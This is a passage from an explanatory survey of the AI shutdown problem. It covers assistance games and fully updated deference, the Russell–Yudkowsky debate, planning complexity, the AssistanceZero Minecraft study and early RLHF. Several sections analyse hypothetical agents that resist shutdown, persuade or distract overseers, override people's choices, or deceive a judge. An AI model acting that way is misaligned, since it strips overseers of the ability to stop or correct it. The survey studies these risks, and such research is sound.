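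It is difficult to build an agent that keeps doubting its own learning. When the agent sees people approach the shutdown button, it will normally revise its beliefs and then trust the revised ones. If it can describe how its learning goes wrong, it can correct for the fault and become confident again. The doubt therefore has to be about faults that the agent can't identify or correct.

The Arbital article compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. Death, who predicts people very well, has told you that whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, you will have made the wrong choice. Settling on either city gives you a reason to prefer the other. Similarly, the agent would have to believe that any conclusion it reaches about its goal is wrong, even after taking this belief into account, and that shutting down is the one exception. The article offers this as a line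 of research and leaves open whether any decision theory could make it work.

Nayebi and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoid this problem by ranking shutdown or deference above the task, so the agent's willingness to stop no longer depends on what it still has to learn.

### If the right goal is on the agent's list

Defenders of objective uncertainty reply that the example combines two problems. In Arbital's example, the goals on the agent's list differ from what people really value. If the right goal were on the list, the agent would be refusing to shut down because it thinks people would be worse off without it. If it is right, people benefit from its resistance and receive the extra 0.25. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and more capable agents should have fewer of those.

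On this view, fully updated deference is a combination of misspecification, where the prior excludes the truth, and the burden of keeping the agent's beliefs accurate, rather than a separate objection. Its defenders admit that this burden could be heavy. Developers may select systems mainly for getting things done, so a company that insists on well-calibrated beliefs could fall behind one that doesn't.

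To a commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, an agent that maximised expected utility and prevented people from shutting it down would seem fine if the other problems with the approach somehow disappeared. He describes such an agent as "aligned but not corrigible".

Human oversight can still be useful to an agent that knows people's values. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote, a robot that knows someone's utility function exactly may lack an important fact that she has, and so may choose an action she knows would be disastrous. The agent could plan to learn such facts too, but the range of facts that might matter is much wider than the range of things people might want.

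The argument in *The Veto Variable* applies only to an agent that regards both its goal and its own competence as settled. Such an agent could be correctly concerned for human welfare and still try to weaken human control, because only a few people hold the off switch. If it adds up the welfare of eight billion people and 100 of them can stop it, even ruining those 100 lives would reduce the total by only about one part in 80 million. Persuading or distracting them might not reduce it at all. But an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to protect the overseers, and that reason does not shrink as the population grows.

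People may also value being able to stop an AI system, apart from any effect on outcomes, and an agent that learns their values could learn this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that many agents that care about human preferences would want to shut down when asked, because ignoring a request tends to risk a worse outcome. The paper calls this the lesson of the Berkeley approach. If overriding people's orders lowered the value of staying on by 0.3, to 0.65, the agent would shut down, because shutting down is worth 0.7. It would do so however much it had learned about people's values, because the wish to be able to stop it is one of those values.

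### If the right goal is missing

An agent whose list of possible goals excludes the right one does the same calculation and also gets 0.95. But this is the value according to the goals on its list, and the value to people may be zero. The agent will learn everything it can, settle on a wrong goal and resist shutdown to pursue it, much as the robot in Carey's sign-error game did.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. People try to switch it off, arguing that it should let them because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. The agent asks what the colour is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. Its uncertainty about what people wanted was real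 but limited to the colour.

A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a milder example. If an agent is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream and you ask for chocolate, it may bring you vanilla anyway because it decides you are embarrassed to admit to such plain tastes.

The goal may be missing because the rule for learning values is bad, not just because the list of goals is incomplete. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a question on a forum, separates learning about the world from the procedure for identifying people's values from what the agent has learned. Any capable agent will become good at learning about the world, and even a hostile one will, since this helps it deceive people. But designers have to write the procedure for identifying values themselves. An alien species would use the same rules of probability but need a different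 procedure, because its agents should identify different values. The designers might even have to specify in advance what counts as a human.

The agent will then protect this procedure, because letting people install a better one is a loss by the values that the present procedure will find. Arbital describes this as the same problem reproduced one level up, with the agent defending a fixed way of arriving at a goal instead of a fixed goal.

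Defenders can propose a prior that leaves nothing out, such as one that gives some probability to every computable utility function. No computer could use such a prior exactly. It also doesn't determine how much a person's behaviour should raise or lower the probability of each function. The agent would still need a model of how people's values affect their behaviour, with all the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

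The agent could also treat a very surprising refusal as a sign that its list of candidate explanations is incomplete. If it had put the chance that calm, well-informed people would want to turn it off at one in a billion, and they did, a sensible person in its position would look for an explanation she had not thought of. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the candidates already on the list. Designers would have to add a rule for inventing new ones, and the agent could have the same reason to defend a bad version of that rule.

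### What this does to the off switch as a safety net

Treating misspecification as a separate problem, as the defenders do, is logically sound, but it will not reassure anyone who expects the prior or the human model to be wrong, because it leaves out the case they are worried about. Christiano's 2015 essay raised that doubt about goal inference in general. Corrigibility attracted researchers who share the doubt because it might let people build advanced agents without first finding a procedure that leads to the right values. If the procedure turned out to be bad, people could shut the agent down and try again. Uncertainty about the objective does not give them that second chance in the long run, because an agent with a bad procedure will eventually trust its results.

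The argument is about what happens when the agent has nearly finished learning our values, which may be a long way off. Until then, objective uncertainty could help, especially in preventing mistakes that come from ignorance of what people want. It helps less against the worst outcomes, because any capable agent will know that people don't want it to kill them. Uncertainty about human wishes is therefore unlikely to stop a dangerous agent from killing people.

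If an agent with a given prior can learn human values, designers could also use that prior in a weaker system before they build a powerful agent. They could let the weaker system learn as much as possible, examine the values it has found, and only then give those values to the powerful agent. The weaker system is much less able to resist, so this approach relies less on an agent's willingness to stop. However, people must be able to recognise wrong values when they examine them. The learning will also never be quite complete, so the powerful agent should still keep some uncertainty about human values.

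The objection also applies to other methods. A researcher who co-wrote a comparison of assistance games and ordinary reward learning said, in a comment on the post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, that the best policies under both would tend to avoid shutdown. Fully updated deference is therefore a reason to doubt that uncertainty solves the shutdown problem, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer learning a reward function and then holding it fixed. In the same discussion, Gleave doubted that strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable, because he would not want an assistant that asks for approval before every minor action.

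### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Alexander later added to his post several objections from Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, along with Yudkowsky's answers. One objection concerns whether designers can give a deep-learning system such a goal at all, which is a separate question, and the others concern deference directly.

Alexander had written that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because somebody still has to write the rules for working out people's preferences and get them right the first time. Russell thought this understated the progress, and said that by Alexander's standard computer science has never made any. He gave the example that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write down a method for calculating square roots and prove that it works.

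Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one is progress towards what he calls a sovereign, an AI so well aligned that nobody needs to stop it. But he denied that it is progress towards an AI that people can stop. A perfect rule would produce a perfect sovereign, which still would not let anyone shut it down, and if the rule were missing a line, the AI would not let anyone add it.

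Russell's next objection was that the argument misunderstands how the agent learns. The agent starts from a weak prior over utility functions and converges gradually as evidence comes in, while acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe. It should never be absolutely certain of something false. The paperclip agent could exist only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours, and Russell thought this case only repeated the old point that an agent with a fixed goal won't want people to switch it off.

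Yudkowsky replied that the agent doesn't have to be certain. It stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting, and then acts with whatever uncertainty remains. It can also anticipate that point and protect itself beforehand.

Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the disputed option of doing nothing and continuing to observe. He argued that this is an action like any other, so the agent can propose it and let people decide. If observing might do harm, for instance because the agent is blocking a railway line, the agent can't be sure that people will allow it and will prefer to ask. Russell saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

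Russell's answer depends on how the agent models people. It works if people are rational in the theorem's sense and the agent knows it. They would then press the button only when shutting the agent down was better for them than letting it continue. The agent could infer from a press that staying on was worth less than 0.7, and that its own figure of 0.95 was wrong. Arbital's agent keeps the 0.95 because it treats the press as evidence about which goal is right, rather than about whether it can be trusted to learn. But an agent that thinks people sometimes press the button by mistake can dismiss the press as a mistake, as Rob does when he is confident about the hotel.

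They also disagreed about how much a small error matters. Alexander had claimed that the argument still applies if the agent's final utility function differs from the true one by only 0.1%. Russell replied that if this means people get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they would unaided. Yudkowsky expected people to get far less, because he thinks any rule anyone knows how to state will lead the agent to a utility function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

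Alexander and Russell were measuring error differently. Russell's 0.1% is the loss in the final outcome, so it is small by definition. But a utility function can also be 99.9% correct in the sense that it omits one item from a list of a thousand. If that item is breathable air, an agent that pursues the other 999 as hard as it can may use up the air. Russell's reply applies to errors whose effects stay small when the agent acts on them, and he and Alexander disagree about whether real errors would be like that.

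On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doesn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thinks the disagreement turns on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Everything Russell wrote makes sense to him if that can't happen, and everything Yudkowsky wrote does if it can.

### Listening without deferring

Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the agent's learning would end, but both expected it to want to learn people's preferences. Neth doubts that every agent would want this. He adds that even an agent that values learning might not defer to people, because what they tell it may not reflect what they want.

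The result that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Some other decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may do the same. Designers might choose these theories because many people are cautious in the same ways and might want their assistants to be too.

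An ordinary agent may also avoid evidence if it doubts its own reasoning. Even with unlimited computing power, its updating could go wrong because it is a physical system, and a sufficiently advanced agent will probably realise this. As with Alice's errors, a little doubt is enough. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, and she never errs, but there is a 2% chance that he will draw the opposite conclusion from her answer. Hearing her answer before deciding is then worth about 39.7 on average, while booking without hearing it is worth 40.

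In Arbital's example, the same self-doubt is helpful, because an agent that thinks it may learn badly has less to gain from staying on to learn and so has more reason to leave the switch alone. Doubt makes an agent less willing to defer when it expects to misread a single answer, but more willing when it expects to go wrong over the long run.

Suppose that Rob reasons perfectly, but there is a 2% chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants. She might be lying, deceiving herself or talking over a bad line. Letting her decide is again worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding for himself is worth 40, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. If she says no, Rob becomes about 84% sure that she would dislike it. But the booking is worth −5 on average if she dislikes it and 45 if she likes it, so its expected value is still positive, at about 2.8.

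Neth concludes that an agent can want to know what people think without deferring to their decisions. Arbital's agent does the same thing over a longer period and with much more at stake. Designers can't solve this by telling the agent that people never mislead it, because an agent that understood people so poorly would fail at many real tasks. Neth's example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break promises.

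According to Neth, this undermines the purpose of the design. Objective uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. But if people's signals can be misleading, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify. He borrows Russell's example of an agent whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. If the agent is confident enough in the plan and slightly distrusts what people tell it, it may go ahead without asking.

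The hotel figures also suggest a limited remedy, which is to penalize Rob for ignoring Alice. He estimates that he gains only about 0.3 by overruling her, so even a small penalty would make him ask. In the table at the start of this section, the gain is 0.25 out of a possible 1, so the penalty would have to be much larger relative to the scale.

### What each side would have to show

Defenders of the design would have to produce a prior and a human model under which the agent's learning ends close to what people really want, measured by the outcome it would bring about rather than by how closely its goal matches theirs on paper. Alternatively, they could show that the agent keeps doubting itself in the right way. In the example, a shutdown attempt must leave it assigning at least a 26% chance to its learning having failed completely. Either result must hold for agents that designers can actually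 build. Neth describes a dilemma in which strong assumptions about an agent's reasoning support useful proofs but may not be true of real agents, while weaker assumptions fit more agents but prove much less.

The critics need to prove more than their examples show. The paperclip agent shows that a bad prior can survive any amount of learning, which Russell doesn't dispute, but not that every prior people could write is bad in this way. Yudkowsky asserts this without proof in the exchange, and Arbital supports it only with the observation that, as of 2017, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal. The critics would also have to show that an agent would have nothing useful left to learn while people still needed to correct it, and that it would gain more than it lost by resisting. It could lose a lot if it had learned that people strongly object to losing control.

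## How hard it is to plan while uncertain about the goal

Uncertainty about the objective makes planning harder, even for an agent with a sound prior and a good model of people, because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn about a person as well as for everything that might happen in the world. The intractability objection is that this calculation is so large that no useful agent could carry it out.

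### Planning over beliefs

Suppose Rob is helping Alice in the kitchen and knows which dish she wants. Rob can plan backwards from the end of the task. It finds the best action and its value for each state of the kitchen at the last step, uses those values to find the best actions one step earlier, and continues back to the start. The best action doesn't depend on how the kitchen reached its current state, so Rob needs only one instruction for each state and step.

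If Rob doesn't know the dish, the right action also depends on what Alice has done so far, because her actions are evidence about what she wants. If she chooses among five actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences after 20 steps, and each could call for a different response. Rob can save memory by compressing a sequence into a belief about the dish, but a belief state "summarises without shrinking" the space of histories (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). Different sequences can produce different beliefs, so the number of beliefs to plan for can also grow exponentially.

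The number of possible plans grows even faster. A plan has to specify a first action, then a second action for each thing Rob might observe, and so on. With only two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five.

### What the classical results prove

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means that doubling the size multiplies the time by no more than some fixed factor. PSPACE contains problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most theorists believe that PSPACE-complete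 problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that planning is P-complete when the agent sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete when part of the state is hidden. In the worst case, even an agent that had done unlimited computation beforehand most likely could not carry out the best policy with a reasonable amount of time and memory while it acts.

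The PSPACE result applies to tasks with a limited number of steps. For tasks with no fixed end, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves a given expected reward. This holds whether or not later rewards count for less. They extended the result to approximate answers only for agents that value all rewards equally, however distant. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 can ignore everything after the hundredth step and lose at most 0.6% of the largest possible total. Such an agent can therefore find a nearly optimal plan despite the undecidability result, though doing so may still take far too long.

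Accepting a nearly optimal plan doesn't make the problem easy in general. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, several kinds of POMDP have, or probably have, no polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a result within a fixed distance of the best one. Designers have to choose between that guarantee and speed.

Planning for two agents can be harder still. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied pairs of agents that share a reward but receive different information. They proved that planning for such a pair is NEXP-complete when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case.

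Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor. Each agent learns the location of one square and has to name a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. The agents' tiles will always fit together only if both agents work from the same plan of the whole floor, and the number of squares can be exponential in the size of the problem's description.

An assistance game also has two players with different information, but the human sees everything the robot sees, so both can work out what the robot believes about θ. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of such a common belief. The assistance game's reduction to a POMDP therefore doesn't cover Garber and colleagues' file-deleting assistant, which knows something about the code that the user doesn't. Planning for that assistant and its user is a two-agent problem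 unless the assistant can share everything it sees.

### Hard cases and ordinary assistants

These are all worst-case results. They prove that some problems of a given kind are hard, but the problems that real assistants face may be easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes of two-agent planning problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P, and found algorithms that solve some useful classes optimally in polynomial time.

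The closest results to the assistance game predate it. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) and a longer paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), describe an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal it can't see. The person has a fixed way of acting for each goal, and the assistant tries to help her as much as possible. Finding the best help is PSPACE-complete, even if the effects of every action are completely predictable.

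To prove this, Fern and colleagues turned a hard logical puzzle into an assistance problem. Each possible goal is one clause of a logical formula. The assistant sets some of the variables, the person sets the others at random, and the assistant earns a reward if the person's clause turns out to be true. The person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. In everyday tasks, a person's early actions usually give some evidence of her goal, such as reaching for the bread when she wants a sandwich.

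They then studied a simpler setting, where the assistant offers to help with one action at a time. If the person would have been happy to take that action anyway, she accepts and the assistant earns a point. If not, she ignores the offer and loses nothing. Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule does well. The assistant considers only the goals that her actions haven't ruled out, and offers an action that would be acceptable under the most probable group of them.

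Each rejected offer at least halves the total probability of the goals that remain. If a user is looking for one of 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant can make at most ten wrong suggestions, however long the search takes. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. Fern and colleagues also tested assistants based on these ideas in two game-like environments and a folder-navigation tool. The assistants substantially reduced people's effort and needed only modest computation. Searching further ahead improved the results slightly but took significantly more computation.

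The bound applies only when wrong suggestions are harmless, like an unwanted folder shortcut, so it doesn't cover Rob's hotel booking, which might be worth −40 to Alice. The setting with the best guarantee therefore excludes the mistakes that an off switch is meant to prevent.

### Removing an exponential factor

The method in the original CIRL paper made planning harder than it needed to be. To turn two players into one, it imagines a coordinator who doesn't know θ and gives the human a complete decision rule, which specifies her action for every possible θ. The number of such rules is

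|human actions|^|goals|

If the human has 5 actions and 10 possible goals, the planner must consider 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules for mapping goals to actions at each step. If the robot also has 5 actions, there are about 49 million combinations of rule and robot action. Each additional goal multiplies the total by five.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this factor. Several of the researchers behind the CIRL paper took part. They observed that a planner working backwards already knows how the robot will respond to each of the human's actions under any plan it is considering. The human knows θ, so the planner can calculate her best action separately for each θ:

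value of a plan for θ = reward now + γ × max over her actions of (expected value for θ of what the robot does next)

Here γ is the discount factor. With 5 actions and 10 goals, the planner makes 50 such calculations for each robot plan and world state, instead of listing all 9,765,625 rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the shortcut still finds an optimal policy.

They tested it in a cooking game where a robot and a simulated person prepare ingredients together, but only the person knows the recipe. The table gives the time each exact method took with two ingredients.

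| Possible recipes | Original method | Method of Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. It also improved approximate planners, which sample possible futures instead of considering all of them. In a game with four recipes and four ingredients, the adapted planner averaged 0.63 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.43 for the standard version, though the scores varied widely. One of the games had about 10 billion states.

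The shortcut removes the exponential growth in the number of decision rules for the human, but the number of possible plans for the robot still grows. Adding ingredients, which gives both players more actions, slowed the exact methods much more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds and the original did not finish within two hours.

Malik and colleagues assume that the human sees the whole state and knows θ. She doesn't have to be perfectly rational, but the robot must know how the value of each action affects her choices. That value depends partly on what the robot does next, so she has to anticipate its response. In one solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. The robot infers from the pause that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup.

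When the simulated person signalled in this way, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if she made errors. When she chose her actions as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she made errors. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the pair more robust to human error, but this benefit depends on whether real people teach. In a very preliminary pilot study, they found some signs that people do. Milli and Dragan's later test with recorded routes is less encouraging, because the robot gained nothing by expecting people to teach.

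### A Minecraft assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

A useful assistant would have to handle far more than a cooking game with six recipes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), from a Berkeley team that included Russell and Dragan, addresses a much larger problem. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the player sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the player builds and removes.

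The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. A player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 point each time either does so incorrectly. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. However, houses have a lot of structure, so a few blocks of one wall reveal something about the others.

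Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the planning problem by fixing the model of the player before training the assistant. The player then becomes part of the environment, so the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. It learns the best response to one kind of player, but the two do not work out a joint strategy, as they would in a full solution of the game.

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't.

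The reward signal was very noisy because it depended on the player's actions as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess about the next block was sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so the signal most clearly favored not building. PPO had to learn from this signal to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time.

The table shows how each assistant performed with a simulated player on houses it had not seen in training. Each PPO row after the first adds a change to the row above.

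| Assistant | Blocks the player placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory of earlier steps | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for choosing the right type of block | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |

The attempts to make PPO work had a safety drawback. An assistant rewarded only for its own actions is no longer playing an assistance game, because it and the human no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can take the same actions itself.

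### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of moves in simulation and concentrates on the promising ones. The search needs to know what each move will lead to and how good the result is. In the Minecraft game, both depend on a blueprint that the assistant can't see, so Laidlaw and colleagues gave the network four outputs, or heads:

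- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant;
- a value head, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- a goal head, which gives the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- a human-action head, which predicts the player's next action.

During the search, the program draws the player's actions from the human-action head and uses the goal head to calculate the expected reward of each step. After each batch of games, it trains the policy head towards the actions the search favoured and the value head towards the rewards that followed. It also trains the goal head on the real blueprints and the human-action head on the player's actual actions. The assistant has no access to the blueprint while playing, but the training program does, so predicting the house is an ordinary learning problem with known answers.

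The goal head also produces only 11,000 numbers, ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, instead of a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, because that reward depends only on what belongs in that location. A task whose parts had value only in combination would require a more complicated belief.

AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and saved the simulated player 42 actions. After training, it did equally well without the tree search, with the policy head choosing every action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's doubts about preparing in advance concern the best possible policy in the worst case. Here, preparation produced a fast, useful policy, though nobody knows how far it is from the best one.

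AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO may come partly from extra experience, since the reported settings amount to about 8.2 million steps of play for AssistanceZero and 4.9 million for PPO. Experience probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried more than 20 versions of PPO. Some of these versions also learned to predict the house, but this didn't help.

### Eight models of the player

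An assistant trained with a simulated player is useful only if real players behave similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players. Two were programs trained to build houses well, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann-rational person of earlier theory. Three imitated recordings of real players. The last three used a method called piKL, which combines imitation with tree search to choose actions that are both typical of people and useful for finishing the house.

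The recordings covered 18 building sessions by five people. In half the sessions they worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped them. The imitation and piKL models came in three versions, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The table shows the versions trained on both. Prediction error is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actions real players took when they built alone.

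| Model of the player | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 80% | 95% |

The two models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The piKL model predicted people's actions almost as well and built at about the same speed as people.

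Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants and the two reward-driven models the worst. This supports the objection that assuming near-rationality for convenience can spoil an assistance game. It also shows that a modest amount of data can provide a better model, at least for a narrow task with a visible goal. The slightly less accurate predictor was the better training partner, so designers can't choose a human model by prediction error alone.

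### How it did with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants, whose training imitated stages in the training of language models. The first learned to predict a player's actions without seeing the blueprint, as an autocomplete tool predicts the next piece of code. The second started from that model and then learned to copy the expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Working with a simulated player, these two assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%.

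In a study, sixteen people each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on average on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

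The assistant's responses to corrections impressed the participants. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, the player removed a single block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer. Nobody had programmed this response. The assistant had learned that people remove blocks that don't belong in the house, so it treated the removal as evidence about the blueprint.

The fine-tuned assistant was a weak competitor because it had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero had millions of steps of simulated play. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for it, but tuning can't make up for missing data. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, in which people usually judge single responses. Such judgments would be hard to make here, because more than half of an assistant's actions in the game are movements, and people would struggle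 to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The study therefore shows that assistance games can beat imitation in this setting, but leaves open whether they beat RLHF.

The experiment's sixteen participants were enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 1.7 and 3.1, but they give little evidence of how the assistant would do with a wider range of people. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior was approximately correct by design. Every goal was a grid of the same ten block types, one of them air. The experiment did not test what the assistant does when a player wants something outside that set, as in Carey's games. Players also had no command to switch the assistant off.

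### From building houses to conversation

At the end of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in the same way. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. The reward parameter θ would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. A second language model would be given the description and play the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations. When the conversation ended, a third model would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

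The assistant would have to discover the task over several turns, and its reward would depend only on the outcome. It would therefore gain by asking a question whenever the answer was worth more than the delay. RLHF as usually practised rewards each response separately, which discourages such questions because a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer. Other methods can also learn over multiple turns, and Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Shani and colleagues on doing so from human preferences. The assistance game adds a hidden goal that stays the same throughout the conversation and determines the reward.

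Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception. An assistant that tricked the simulated user into believing the task was complete would still get a low score, because the judge knows what the user wanted. In a programming version, θ could be a set of tests the finished code must pass. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs she would never notice.

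This arrangement bases the reward on the judge's opinion instead of the user's. An assistant that learned to fool the judge would still be rewarded for deception, and a consistent mistake by the judge would act like an error in the reward function. Hidden tests are harder to cheat, but they cover only what the test writers thought of.

The Minecraft results also suggest caution about simulated users. The most capable simulated builders were the least like people and the worst training partners. A language model playing a user might state the user's wishes more clearly than most people would, or answer questions that a real user would ignore. An assistant trained with it would then treat people's answers as more informative than they are. Developers could compare the simulated users with records of real conversations, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with building sessions, but those records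 often leave out people's goals.

The outline doesn't specify a training algorithm. Tree search over whole messages would be much harder than over blocks, because there are so many possible messages. But a language model has already learned a lot about what people tend to want, so it might avoid the early phase in which almost every action PPO tried was a mistake. In that case, ordinary reinforcement learning might be enough.

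### Which part of the objection survives

AssistanceZero is a counterexample to the claim that no agent can plan usefully while it is uncertain about a complicated goal. It is consistent with the complexity theorems because it doesn't find an optimal policy or guarantee anything about the worst case. The same is true of most successful programs for chess, driving and conversation, and engineers still use them.

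The theorems also give little reason to prefer another design, because the difficulty is in the task itself. Any assistant that tries to help somebody well over many steps without knowing their goal will face it. A method that rates one response at a time is easier to run because it leaves out most of that task. This can be sensible if users state their goals clearly in their first message, but when they don't, the assistant loses the benefit of asking.

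The difficulty of planning is a more serious problem for the safety argument. The off-switch theorem and the later results of Carey and Everitt describe agents that choose optimally, so they don't automatically apply to an agent that plans approximately. In the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the booking, asking her is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40. If Rob overestimates the value of booking by 2%, it will book without asking, even though its prior and its model of Alice are correct. The gap between the two values shrinks as Rob learns more, so its planning has to become more accurate to keep it willing to ask.

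The Minecraft experiment provides no evidence on how large such errors are in practice. An assistant that removes a whole layer of blocks after one correction is responding well to information about its goal, but it never has to give up reward it expects to earn by continuing. Researchers could test this by adding a stop command to the game and giving some players buildings unlike the training houses. The assistant would then sometimes be confident and wrong when the player told it to stop.

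## What the labs trained instead, and how much uncertainty it kept

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method the frontier labs adopted, began as a very restricted assistance game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described an early version developed at OpenAI and DeepMind, and noted that the work could be seen as an instance of the Berkeley framework in which the human can only state preferences.

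"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" aimed to train agents on tasks whose reward functions are hard to write. Inverse reinforcement learning would have required demonstrations, and a person can't control a one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip, though she can recognise a good one. Having somebody reward every action would have taken too much human time, because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

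### From comparisons to a reward model

The method has three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent's policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.

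The second step needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. Christiano and colleagues used

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

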